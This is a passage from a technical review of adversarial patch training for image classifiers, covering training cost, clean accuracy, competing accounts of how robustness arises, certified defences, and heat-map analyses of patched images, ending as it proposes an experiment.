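Metzen and colleagues report that meta adversarial training, which stores a thousand patches, took about two days on a single V100 data-centre graphics processor. Ordinary training on the same images took about 11 hours. Most of the extra time is spent on the five attack steps per image, since adversarial training that builds every patch from noise in five steps took only an hour less than meta adversarial training.

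Five attack steps, five forward passes to choose a stored patch and one weight update come to 23 units per image, nearly eight times the three units of ordinary training, but the measured ratio is about 4.4. One reason may be that an attack needs gradients only for the patch's pixels and can skip those for the network's weights, which make up about half the work of a backward pass. If so, the illustration based on Rao and colleagues' settings also somewhat overstates the compute required.

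Gittings and colleagues needed only two to three hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, to train their ImageNet networks against generated patches. But they only fine-tuned pretrained networks, and they cannot have made many passes through ImageNet. They show patches from as late as epoch 2,500. If three hours covers all those epochs, each lasted about four seconds, which is far too short to process 1.2 million images, so an "epoch" here must mean a small sample of the training set.

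Yu (2021), in *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, calls the computational overhead of patch adversarial training extremely high and says no one had shown it to be feasible on datasets as large as ImageNet. Gittings and colleagues had shown this a year earlier, at least for fine-tuning. None of the five classifier designs involves training an ImageNet network from scratch against patches.

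Adversarial training does not slow classification, because it leaves the network's architecture unchanged. Gittings and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds for a classification with VGG-19, with or without their training. Two defences that clean up the image before classifying it took 0.32 and 1.35 seconds.

Certified defences, which can prove for some images that no patch up to a given size will change the answer, may need far more compute per image. PatchCleanser, for example, classifies an image repeatedly while covering different parts of it. This takes up to 666 forward passes per image in the setup used in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Patch adversarial training gives no such proof, but it adds computation only during training.

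### Accuracy on clean images

Small-perturbation training usually lowers clean accuracy. Patch training has mostly preserved or even raised it, except on one set of traffic signs.

| Work | Test images and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, patch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | CIFAR10 | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Rao and colleagues | German traffic signs | 97.3% | 97.3% |
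| Metzen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 55% | 59% |
| Wu and colleagues | Faces of ten people | 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | US traffic signs | 98.7% | 92.5% or 95.8% |
| Gittings and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-19 | 69.2% | 72.5% |
| Gittings and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| Gittings and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 78.8% | 80.3% |

The figures for Rao and colleagues come from the network trained with the full position search and 25 steps. On CIFAR10, its clean error fell from 9.7% to 8.8%, or about 90 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

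Metzen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between patches and small perturbations, because they used the same training method for both. On Tiny ImageNet, averaged over five runs, training against patches raised clean accuracy from 55% to 59%, while training against attacks that could change every pixel by up to 20 on a scale from 0 to 255 lowered it to 48%. Universal adversarial training, which keeps updating a single patch, lowered clean accuracy to 49%, so training against patches does not always preserve it. With only one patch in each batch, the network may adapt too closely to that patch, while a thousand different patches force it to learn something more general.

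On the US traffic signs, Wu and colleagues found that patch training clearly reduced clean accuracy. Their ordinary network misclassified about 15 of 1,148 clean signs. After patch training, the number rose to 86 with the exhaustive position search and 48 with the gradient shortlist. In their main text, they give the resulting accuracy as about 95%. The exhaustive search reduced clean accuracy more than the shortlist did with both rectangle shapes and at every number of attack steps they tried. The loss may come from hiding the most informative part of the sign, which the exhaustive search is better at finding.

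On these signs, small-perturbation training reduced clean accuracy less than patch training did. When Wu and colleagues trained in stages up to a limit of 8 per pixel, clean accuracy was 98.7%, and with a limit of 16 it was 97.0%. On the faces, small-perturbation training did more harm, as it usually does. Training in stages up to 16 lowered clean accuracy to 94.2%, while patch training did not lower it.

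On ImageNet, Gittings and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on the ten classes that their generated patches imitate. It rose from 61.6% to 90.8% for VGG-19, from 70.4% to 86.8% for Inception-v3 and from 77.2% to 88.4% for Inception-ResNet-v2. Much of this improvement came from including real photographs of these classes in the training loss, which gave the networks a great deal of extra training on ten of the 1,000 classes.

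Those ten classes make up only 1% of the test images, so VGG-19's 29-point rise on them accounts for just 0.3 points of its 3.3-point rise in overall accuracy. The rest may have come from the patches or from the additional training itself. A network given the same additional training without patches would have shown which, but Gittings and colleagues do not report one.

### Why clean accuracy often survives

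Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so far from clean ones in pixel values that learning to classify them does not interfere with how the network classifies clean images. They add that patches might act as regularization, making it harder for the network to fit accidental details of its training images. Metzen and colleagues also attribute their gain to regularization.

Distance alone cannot explain the results. Clean accuracy fell with the patches that Wu and colleagues used on traffic signs, even though those also replace a whole block of pixels. It also fell in universal adversarial training, where the single patch was as large as each of the thousand stored patches. A more plausible explanation is that a patch, unlike a small perturbation, leaves most of the image untouched. The network can still use fine detail there, whereas an attack on every pixel can corrupt it across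 the whole image.

If the regularization account is right, patches of random noise should also help, even though no attack has optimized them. In Rao and colleagues' results they did, lowering clean error from 9.7% to 9.1% on CIFAR10 and from 2.7% to 2.0% on the German signs. Optimized patches with the full search lowered it only slightly further on CIFAR10, to 8.8%, and left it at 2.7% on the signs. Much of the benefit seems to come from covering varied parts of the image, which takes almost no extra compute.

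Training with patches in a fixed corner raised clean error to 10.1% on CIFAR10 but lowered it to 2.1% on the signs. The differences on the signs are small, however. In a test set of 1,273 images, a change of 0.7 percentage points is about nine signs.

Covering parts of an image can only help if the rest still shows what the object is. Saxena and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs by placing a blank 9 × 9 pixel mask at different positions on 32 × 32 images. A mask at the border made an ordinarily trained network misclassify about 3% of images. A mask over the centre made it misclassify 50% to 59%, because signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. Rao and colleagues used signs from the same collection but kept patches off the centre, so their training avoided the most damaging positions, whereas Wu and colleagues searched for them.

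Saxena and colleagues trained networks only on images with one or two blank masks, often over the centre. Clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.3% for a small network and from 99.2% to 97.9% for a ResNet-50. These losses are smaller than those of Wu and colleagues, even though two masks can hide up to 16% of the image and the rectangles only 5%. Hiding the symbol may therefore account for only part of the loss on the US signs. The rest could come from the optimized pixels, the deliberate choice of the worst position, or differences between the datasets and networks.

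Photographs of animals and everyday objects usually contain more redundant evidence than a speed-limit sign. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose even though patches often hid part of the object and the training included no clean images. So training does not always need a protected centre or a separate set of clean images. Hiding the eyes or upper lip also did not hurt accuracy on the faces, though telling only ten people apart is a fairly easy task.

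### Results on larger images

The clearest gains in clean accuracy appear with small images and networks that had plenty of room to improve. The ordinary Tiny ImageNet network, for example, classified only 55% of images correctly. Regularization might add little to a stronger network whose training already includes varied cropping, masking and mixing of images.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 ImageNet networks trained to resist small perturbations with ordinary ones. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 17.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary network and 9.5 points below that of the median one. The first gap partly reflects differences in architecture, but robust networks were still substantially less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design.

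No comparable figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist for patch adversarial training on the full ImageNet. *CertMask* (2025) develops a certified defence against patches and uses ImageNet, but it fine-tunes its networks with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image. Cutout needs no attack during training, so it avoids the main computational burden of optimized patches.

The closest recent evidence comes from object detection. Lee and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, using equal numbers of clean and patched images to protect clean accuracy. Their detector was still somewhat less accurate on clean images than the one trained without patches.

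## Two accounts of what the training changes

A patch covers part of an image, which removes any evidence for the correct class there, and its own pixels add evidence for a wrong class. A network could become more robust by handling either effect better, and its accuracy on clean images would not show which.

### Removed evidence and false evidence

The distinction can be made exact with local logits, whose mean gives the class scores of the whole image, as in the decomposition that Karjauv uses. Let $m_i$ be the margin of cell $i$, meaning its local logit for the correct class minus its local logit for the attacker's class. The network prefers the correct class if the margins of all cells add up to more than zero. Suppose a patch affects the cells in a set $P$, wiping out their margins and adding false evidence $a_i$ to each. The total margin is then

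$$M' = \sum_{i} m_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in P} m_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in P} a_i.$$

The middle sum is the removed evidence, and the last sum is the false evidence. The last sum is usually small for a plain grey square but can be very large for an optimized patch.

Robustness to natural corruption does not guarantee robustness to adversarial patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) compares convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to weight each square. The transformers were more robust than the convolutional networks when natural corruptions damaged some of the squares, because attention gave the damaged squares little weight. They were less robust when an attacker optimized the squares to mislead the model, because attention shifted towards those squares.

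In convolutional networks, patches seem to cause harm mainly by adding false evidence. Yu measured how far a patch covering 5% of the image changes ResNet-50's features at the patch's position. In the last feature map, the norm of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was on average 3.39 times that of the typical clean feature vector. Erasing the features at a typical position would give a ratio of only about 1, because the change would be as large as the features themselves. The patch's ratio was 1.05 in an early part of the network and grew with depth, so the false evidence builds up from layer to layer.

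### The spreading account

According to the spreading account, patch training makes the network use more of the scene. Positive margins appear in more cells, and no small group of cells accounts for most of the total. Training should encourage this because the patch covers different regions in different images, and the network has to classify each image from the uncovered regions.

The idea is older than patch training. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, argued that Cutout masks make a network use more of the context and depend less on a few key features. They compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10, one trained with Cutout and one without. In the deeper layers, the Cutout network had more features that responded at least moderately, which they took as a sign that it used a wider variety of features. But they sorted the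 responses by strength, which does not show where in the image the features were, so several could have been responding to the same part of an object, such as a wheel.

The strongest case for patch training itself comes from two of the classifier designs. Rao and colleagues conclude from maps of patch positions that their training shrinks the image area vulnerable to patches. If patches used to work almost anywhere and now work only in a few places, most regions can no longer determine the prediction on their own. Gittings and colleagues claim that their training gave the network real robustness rather than merely teaching it to ignore specific patches, citing its resistance to patches from two attack methods that they had not used in training.

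### The discounting account

According to the discounting account, the network weighs the scene as it did before and learns only to recognize patch-like regions and give them little weight. The margins $m_i$ on a clean image stay the same. On a patched image, the false evidence $a_i$ shrinks towards zero if the network recognizes the patch.

The best support for this account comes from Metzen and colleagues, who warn that a network easily overfits a narrow set of training patches, and even a single patch that keeps changing. Their tests of networks trained on too narrow a range of patches support this. If training only taught a network to use more of the scene, the look of the training patches should matter much less, since patches of the same size hide the same amount of the image.

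Metzen and colleagues avoid the problem by training on a thousand varied patches, but their success fits both accounts. Variety could force the network to use more of the scene or teach it to recognize a broader class of patches. The claim of Gittings and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. A network that ignored any region with garish colours and unnatural texture would resist patches from several attack methods without being limited to specific patches.

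Discounting image regions can work very well when engineers build it into the network. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested compositional networks, which replace the usual classification head with a model of how an object's parts are arranged. For each cell of the feature map, the head compares how well the features fit a model of the object and a model of clutter, which is learned from natural images without the object. The head ignores cells where the clutter model fits better.

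Cosgrove and colleagues tested two attacks on PASCAL3D+, an object-recognition dataset. Both attacks query the network without access to its gradients and use a single patch covering up to 10% of the image. They succeeded on 91.6% and 99.6% of the images that an ordinary VGG16 had classified correctly, but on only 7.8% and 18.0% for the compositional network. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 98.8% and 98.2%. The compositional network was trained without adversarial patches. It did not need them because it ignores whatever does not look like part of the object.

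The method did less well on German traffic signs. Its clean accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for VGG16, because the compositional network confused similar signs, such as those for different speed limits.

No author defends either account in its pure form, and a real network could do some of both. The two extremes are useful because they lead to different predictions.

### A worked example

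Suppose the margins in a 7 × 7 grid add up to 90. A concentrated network has +6 in each of 15 cells, and a spread network has +2 in each of 45. The other cells contribute nothing. A patch then affects 9 of the cells that contain evidence.

| | Concentrated network | Spread network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 90 | 90 |
| Patch removes the evidence in 9 cells | 36 | 72 |
| Patch also adds false evidence of 5 per cell | −9 | +27 |
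| Patch also adds false evidence of 10 per cell | −54 | −18 |

If the patch only removes evidence, both networks still give the right answer. If it adds false evidence, the concentrated network fails once that evidence exceeds 4 per cell, and the spread network fails once it exceeds 8. Spreading the evidence therefore doubles the strength the patch needs, but the attacker can still defeat the spread network unless something limits the false evidence to 8 per cell.

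Discounting would provide such a limit. If the concentrated network recognized the patch and reduced its false evidence to zero, a margin of 36 would remain and the network would answer correctly. The limit would disappear if the attacker found a patch that the network did not recognize.

The example also shows why a smaller vulnerable area does not prove that evidence has spread. Suppose the concentrated network's 15 cells form a block three cells high and five wide, and the patch affects a 3 × 3 block, which has 25 possible positions. With unlimited false evidence, the attack works in all 25. With a limit of 5 per cell, it works only in the 3 positions where the patch lies entirely on the evidence. The vulnerable area has shrunk by 88%, but the network relies on the same cells as before. The finding of Rao and colleagues is therefore what one would expect from a network that has learned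 only to limit false evidence.

Using more of the scene can even help an attacker. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes contextual reasoning as both useful and risky, because patches can exploit a detector's use of an object's surroundings. In the worked example, where each affected cell adds false evidence of 5, the spread network can tolerate 12 affected cells and the concentrated one 8. But if the spread network's cells draw on more distant pixels, a patch of the same size may affect more than 12 of them.

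### Training on patches with random content

Rao and colleagues trained a control network on patches of random pixel values, which cover part of the scene but contain no optimized false evidence. This tests how much tolerance of missing evidence helps on its own. On CIFAR10 the control network's robust error was 99.9%, practically the same as an ordinary network's.

The control network was slightly harder to fool than this figure suggests. Against an attack with random placement and 10 steps, its error was 54.7%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With 1,000 steps, the control network's error rose to 97.5%. Training on random content had made harmful patches harder to find but had not removed them.

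On the traffic signs, random content helped somewhat more. It lowered robust error from 98.8% to 79.9%, while optimized patches lowered it to 10.6%.

These results count against the idea that tolerance of missing regions explains the success of patch training. But Rao and colleagues kept all patches out of the image's centre, so the random patches never hid what was probably the most important evidence. The control network may therefore not have learned to rely much on other regions. A stricter test would also hide the centre, as mask-aware training does.

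### Designs that limit false evidence directly

Some defences limit how much any image region can contribute to the output, without changing how the network has learned to weigh regions. Their results show how well such a limit protects a network without patch-based adversarial training.

Yu's method, feature-norm clipping, adds a layer after each main block of a convolutional network. The layer compares the norm of every cell's feature vector $f_i$ with the average norm in that map and shortens any vector that is too long:

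$$g_i = \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_i\rVert,\; \alpha\,\bar{n}\big), \qquad \bar{n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\lVert f_j\rVert.$$

Here $g_i$ is the shortened vector and $\alpha$ sets the limit, typically between 1 and 1.1 times the average. The vector's direction, which carries the information about what the cell contains, stays the same.

The limit is proportional to the average norm of all cells, including the patch's own. If 48 cells have a norm of 10 and the patch gives one cell a norm of 490, the average is 19.8, so clipping with $\alpha = 1$ still leaves the patch's cell with almost twice the norm of the others. A larger norm in that cell would raise the limit further. This may be one reason the method needs clipping at many depths. Yu found that accuracy under attack fell when the network had too few clipping layers.

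With $\alpha = 1.1$, ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy under universal patches rose from 0.3% to about 59.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. Yu optimized the patches against the network with its clipping layers in place. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was 58.3% under universal patches and 50.6% under patches optimized for a single image.

Yu updated only the statistics that the network's normalization layers use, which takes a pass through the training data, and did not retrain the weights. An ordinary ResNet-50 therefore already has enough evidence outside the patch to classify most of these images once the patch can no longer dominate the average. Patch training could achieve a good deal just by limiting false evidence, without making the network rely on more of the image.

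Yu also combined clipping with the patch training of Wu and colleagues on CIFAR10. Under universal patches, a ResNet-110 had an accuracy of 28.1% with neither method, 46.9% with patch training, 54.7% with clipping and 68.0% with both. Patch training evidently adds something that clipping alone does not. It could make the network spread its evidence more widely, or discount the patch so that its contribution falls well below the clipping limit.

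PatchGuard, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, goes further and removes suspicious cells. It needs a network with small receptive fields, so that a patch can affect only a few cells. In BagNet-17, each cell depends on 17 × 17 pixels, and the network turns the image into a grid of 26 × 26 cells. A patch covering 3% of the image can affect at most a 7 × 7 block of cells, or about 7% of the grid.

PatchGuard computes each class's score in four steps:

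1. Set all negative local logits for the class to zero.
2. Slide a window the size of the largest affected block over the grid.
3. Find the position where the window contains the most evidence for the class, and remove those cells.
4. Add up what remains.

PatchGuard predicts the class with the highest remaining score. If an attacker puts enough false evidence into the patch to make its block the strongest for the wrong class, PatchGuard removes that block. Otherwise, it removes another block that holds at least as much evidence as the patch added. Either way, the wrong class keeps no more than its clean evidence outside the patch. The correct class may lose the cells under the patch and one other block. If its remaining score is still higher than every other class's for every possible patch position, no patch of that size can change the prediction.

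On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 83.0% of images against a 3% patch, with a clean accuracy of 94.8%. An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, certified 45.9%. It only limits each cell, by squeezing every local logit into the range from −1 to 1, so $k$ corrupted cells can shift the margin by at most $2k$. Part of the difference may come from training, since Xiang and colleagues also trained their network to do well in the certification test. On the full ImageNet, the small receptive fields hurt performance. PatchGuard's clean accuracy was 54.1%, and it certified 19.7% of images.

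Xiang and colleagues also measured how removing evidence affects BagNet-17 without any defence. They deleted an 8 × 8 block of cells at every possible position on ImageNette, and average accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.7%. For 8.5% of the images, at least one position led to a wrong answer, but 4.1% were wrong even with nothing deleted. On this easy task, an ordinary network's evidence is already spread widely enough to survive the loss of almost any one block.

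### Mask-aware training

Traffic signs are different because recognising them depends heavily on the small symbol at the centre. Saxena and colleagues worked on this problem using PatchCleanser, a certified defence that covers false evidence with masks. Wherever a patch is placed, at least one mask hides it completely. PatchCleanser classifies the image under each mask and, if the predictions differ, adds a second mask to check whether a minority prediction is stable. The final prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks.

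PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of the signs with an ordinary ResNet-50, and 1.7% with a smaller network, which had no certified speed-limit signs. Saxena and colleagues trained the networks on images covered by the defence's own masks. This mask-aware training raised certified accuracy to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network.

Certification is also a strict test of whether a network relies on particular regions, because it checks the prediction with each region removed. After mask-aware training, the ResNet-50 recognized 60.0% of the signs no matter which regions the masks hid. This is good evidence that training on occlusions can make a network use more of the image.

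Saxena and colleagues also attacked the networks without PatchCleanser, using optimized patches that covered 2.4% of the image. Mask-aware training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 76.6% to 80.7% and lowered the smaller network's from 76.1% to 70.0%. With PatchCleanser, both improved, the ResNet-50 from 74.6% to 85.7% and the smaller network from 72.8% to 80.9%. They trained each network only once, so small differences could be chance. But the pattern matches the worked example, in which spreading the evidence protects the network only if something also limits the false evidence. The training masks often hid the centre of the image, so random content probably didn't fail in Rao and colleagues' control only because the centre was protected.

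*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) improved PatchCleanser by changing how the training masks are chosen. The method tries each mask, keeps the one that raises the loss most, then does the same for a second mask. This raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% with random Cutout to 62.3%, against a patch covering 3% of the image. DeVries and Taylor had found that hiding the most active features improved clean accuracy no more than hiding random squares, so choosing what to hide seems to matter more when the network has to withstand the worst possible mask.

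### What each account predicts

Heat maps of patched images cannot distinguish the two accounts, because under both, a trained network responds less to the patch and the map for the attacker's class should fade there. Clean images are more informative. If training spreads the evidence, the map for the correct class should cover more of the scene than before, and blanking out any one region should lower that class's score less. If training only teaches the network to discount patches, the map and the effect of blanking should stay about the same.

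The accounts also differ on patches that look unlike those used in training. Under the spreading account, robustness should depend mainly on a patch's size and position. Under the discounting account, robustness should fall as patches look less like the training patches, even if their size and position stay the same. Under that account, the network might also ignore real objects that look like patches.

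An adaptive attacker can search for a patch that the network fails to recognize. If the network depends on discounting, such a patch regains its full effect, and the error should climb towards that of an undefended network as the search gets longer. Spreading alone would also fail eventually, because the attacker can keep adding false evidence to each cell. A high error after a long attack shows that nothing effectively limits the false evidence, but not how widely the network spreads its real evidence. If the error levels off, the network may have such a limit, or the search may be stuck. Restarts and different attack methods can help distinguish these two cases.

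## Where trained classifiers look and where they remain vulnerable

If patch training makes a network use more of the scene, its heat map for a clean image should cover a larger area after training. Gittings and colleagues published the closest comparison to this, but for only one photograph.

### A shark and a wallaby patch

Gittings and colleagues started with a photograph of a great white shark and added a patch to a copy, optimized to get the image classified as a wallaby. They then drew Grad-CAM maps of both images for the shark and wallaby classes, using a VGG network with and without their adversarial training.

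| Image | Class | Ordinary network | Patch-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Shark | Heat on the shark | Heat on the shark |
| Clean | Wallaby | Little heat, in an arbitrary place | Little heat, in an arbitrary place |
| Patched | Shark | Weak heat, on the uncovered part of the shark | Heat on the uncovered part of the shark |
| Patched | Wallaby | Strong heat on the patch | Little heat |

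The two networks' maps of the clean photograph look alike, as the discounting account predicts. Their maps of the patched copy also fit that account. The ordinary network's shark map still highlights the uncovered part of the shark, so the network had evidence for the right class, but the patch outweighed it. The trained network's shark map highlights the same area, and the strong wallaby response at the patch is gone. Nothing in these maps suggests that the trained network used extra evidence from elsewhere in the scene.

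Still, this is weak evidence against spreading. Gittings and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network with a very low learning rate, so its maps for clean images might have stayed much the same whatever the training images contained. The maps of a network trained on patches from scratch could look different. A moderate change in how widely the evidence is spread would also be hard to see on a coarse, colour-coded map. The example also shows an attack that the trained network withstood, and Gittings and colleagues don't say which network the patch was optimized against. It fooled the ordinary network, so it may have been made for that one.

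The faint wallaby map adds little information once we know that the trained network predicted "shark", because a class with a low score usually has a faint map. This link is weaker in VGG networks because of their fully connected layers.

### Patches that leave no heat

There is a more general problem with reading heat maps of attacked images, which is that a patch can determine the answer without showing up on the map. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, optimized patches to do exactly this. They minimized

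$$L(\tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in P} \hat{G}^{\,t}_i(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the patched image, $t$ the class the attacker wants and $L$ the usual loss, which is low when the network predicts $t$. $\hat{G}^{\,t}$ is the Grad-CAM map for that class, scaled to add up to 1, and $P$ is the area of the patch. The second term therefore penalizes heat inside the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

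Each patch sat in a corner of the image and covered 8.2% of it, so an even heat map would put 8.2% of its heat inside the patch.

| Network | Heat inside ordinary patch | Heat inside hidden patch | Success of ordinary patch | Success of hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

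Hiding the patches from the heatmap made the attack somewhat less successful, but most of them still caused the network to predict the attacker's chosen class. Subramanya and colleagues also shifted heat towards a corner that the patch did not touch, raising that corner's share of the heat from 1.7% to 7.6%.

The attacker changed only the pixels inside the patch, so the patch must have caused the wrong answer. It could do this in at least two ways without heat appearing over the patch itself. It can add evidence for the target class in cells outside its own area, so that the heat appears there. It can also lower the scores of competing classes, which the map for the target class does not show.

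Some patches contained almost no heat even though they weren't designed to hide from heat maps. Subramanya and colleagues tested universal patches on a network trained specifically to produce better heat maps. The ordinary patch for "bus" contained 0.0% of the heat and the one for "potted plant" 1.1%, yet they succeeded on 92.6% and 98.7% of images. For most of the other 18 classes, the patch contained more than 60% of the heat.

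Patches were harder to hide from occlusion maps, which record how far a class score falls when a small black box covers each part of the image. On the same kind of network, ordinary patches accounted for 80.4% of the occlusion map and hidden ones for 31.6%, which is still almost four times the patch's share of the image. Subramanya and colleagues optimized the patches only against Grad-CAM, so an attack aimed at occlusion maps might do better.

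An attack can also avoid the peak of the heat map without penalizing heat. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed patches that people hardly notice by placing them where the eye tolerates large changes and preserving each pixel's base colour. The patches cover 14% of the image and made ResNet-50 give the chosen class for 99.5% of the ImageNet images tested. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in 53.7% of the ResNet-50 cases, and in about 70% on average over four networks, two of them transformers. This measure is cruder than the share of heat, because a patch can contain a lot of heat without containing the hottest point.

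So a lack of heat on a patch does not show that the network ignores it. This objection is weaker for clean images, where nobody has optimized pixels to distort the map. Clean images are also where the spreading and discounting accounts differ.

### Sensitivity is not contribution

Plain gradient maps are even less useful for finding what a network relies on. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, the gradient maps of an ordinarily trained ResNet look similar with and without a successful patch. For ResNet-50, patches of 16 × 16 pixels covered 0.51% of the image and contained 0.55% of the total gradient of the wrong class. Patches of 32 × 32 pixels covered 2.04% and contained 2.08%, so in both cases the patch pixels were about as sensitive as average. In a vision transformer of similar size, the patches contained 2.21% and 6.31% of the gradient.

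This agrees with earlier results from Karmon and colleagues, who worried that a patch so inconspicuous to the network might be hard to defend against.

Low gradients don't mean that the patch contributes little. With average pooling and a linear head, the gradient of a class's score $z_c$ with respect to the features $h_i$ of cell $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\theta_c}{N},$$

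where $\theta_c$ holds the head's weights for the class. This is the same for all $N$ cells, however much each one contributes. Suppose the patch's cell has a local logit of 490 and every other cell has 10. The patch's cell then supplies half the score in a 7 × 7 grid, but a small change to its features has no more effect than the same change anywhere else. Gradients with respect to the pixels start from this constant and pass back through the earlier layers, so there is no reason for them to be larger at the patch. Grad-CAM multiplies the gradient by the features themselves, which is why it usually does find an ordinary patch.

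*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* also shows ResNet feature maps averaged over all channels, and the patch hardly stands out there either. This average ignores the classification head's weights, so it would barely change if a patch strengthened the channels that matter for one class and weakened others. The patches were also much smaller than those Subramanya and colleagues used. The comparison is useful for understanding ordinary networks, but it includes no patch-trained ones.

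### Where patches still succeed

Rao and colleagues mapped the positions where patches work. They ran their attack with the full position search 1,000 times, with ten steps per run, and counted how often the patch ended up in each position. A second set of maps includes only the runs that caused an error.

Nearly every permitted patch position could cause an error in the ordinary network and in the control network trained on patches with random content. For networks trained on optimized patches, the patch had to move to specific positions to cause an error, and many of its final positions caused none. None of the 1,000 runs succeeded against the network trained with the full search.

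Rao and colleagues do not state how many images these maps cover, but it is probably just one. On the CIFAR10 test set, an attack with only 50 steps and three restarts raises the fully trained network's error to 24.4%, well above its clean error, so a map covering many test images would almost certainly have included some successful attacks.

The sampling is also thin. An 8 × 8 patch has 625 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image, and protecting the centre leaves 336. Each position gets about three runs, fewer where the search tends to move the patch away, and each run lasts only ten steps. A vulnerable position can easily look safe if a successful attack there requires a lucky start or a longer search.

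The maps leave out the protected centre, but even a complete map would not show how much of the scene the network uses, because limiting false evidence is enough to shrink the vulnerable area, as in the worked example. The control network's map supports this reading. That network was trained on many images with a block of the scene missing, yet it remained vulnerable at nearly every position.

A position may be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows there. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, patches fooled ResNets most often near the centre of the image. The centre was still the most vulnerable area in a set of photographs whose main objects were in the corners, so the pattern does not arise only because photographers tend to centre the object. The suggested explanation is that central pixels affect more of the network's units than edge pixels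 do. If so, a map of successful positions partly reflects how much of the network a patch can affect from each position, as well as how the network weighs the image content there.

### Trying every position

A more reliable map requires testing every position on many images. Kimhi and colleagues did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 in a position sweep they call PatchMap. In their August 2025 preprint, they describe applying ten ready-made patches in three sizes to all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. In the introduction to the December 2025 journal version, they give two patches and 2,000 images, though they repeat the larger numbers later. The smaller numbers fit their total of 150 million predictions, since 2,000 images × 2 patches × 3 sizes × 12,544 positions is about 150 million.

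Even at 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the two patches caused an error in at least one position for 69% and 71% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The maps include no comparison with a plain grey square, so they cannot separate the effect of the patch's content from the effect of covering part of the image.

A further experiment by Kimhi and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They used an image-segmentation network to estimate which pixels belonged to an object, then placed the patch where it covered the most object pixels. They chose this location without using the classifier under attack. They attacked both the ordinary ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained on small perturbations. The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which each 50 × 50 patch caused an error.

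| Patch | Ordinary, random position | Ordinary, on the object | Small-perturbation training, random position | Small-perturbation training, on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 39% | 46% | 36% | 39% |
| Electric guitar | 32% | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 33% | 37% | 21% | 26% |

Covering the object helped the attack on both networks, but only by 3 to 7 percentage points. Small-perturbation training reduced this advantage for the plate and slightly increased it for the other two patches, so there is no clear sign that it changed how much the network depends on the object's area.

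The second network was trained without patches, so these figures do not measure the effect of patch training. The patches were also ready-made, and an attacker who optimized patches against each network would probably have done better.

The small advantage is consistent with a suggestion by Kimhi and colleagues in the journal version that a patch often acts like a new object added to the scene. If so, covering the old object may achieve little more than placing the patch beside it. They found exceptions in large objects with one distinctive part, such as a dog's head, where a patch did more damage. This suggests that patches harm ordinary networks mainly by adding false evidence, and also by removing real evidence when they hide something important.

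### Measuring reliance before and after training

No published work seems to have compared otherwise identical networks with and without patch training on their local logits, the spread of their heat maps across many clean images, or their deletion curves, though the experiment would not be difficult. Deletion curves plot how a class score falls as more of the image is removed.

An experiment could use the CIFAR10 setup of Rao and colleagues, who have released their code. Their network, ResNet-20, ends in average pooling and a linear head, and its last feature map has 8 × 8 cells. The experimenter would train three versions from the same initial weights: one on ordinary images, one with patches of random content and one with optimized patches. The random-content version is included because a network trained only on ordinary images may do badly when a square covers part of an image, whatever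 the square contains. Repeating the training several times would show how much the versions differ by chance. Training another set with patches allowed over the centre would also be worthwhile.

All comparisons would use clean images that every version classifies correctly. There are four things to measure.

**The spread of local evidence.** Let $m_i$ again be the margin of cell $i$, now measured against the strongest wrong class in the whole image. The head's constant terms should be left out, because they are the same in every cell and would make the evidence look more evenly spread than it is. With $m_i^+$ equal to $m_i$ where it is positive and zero elsewhere, the effective number of cells is

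$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i m_i^+\big)^2}{\sum_i (m_i^+)^2}.$$

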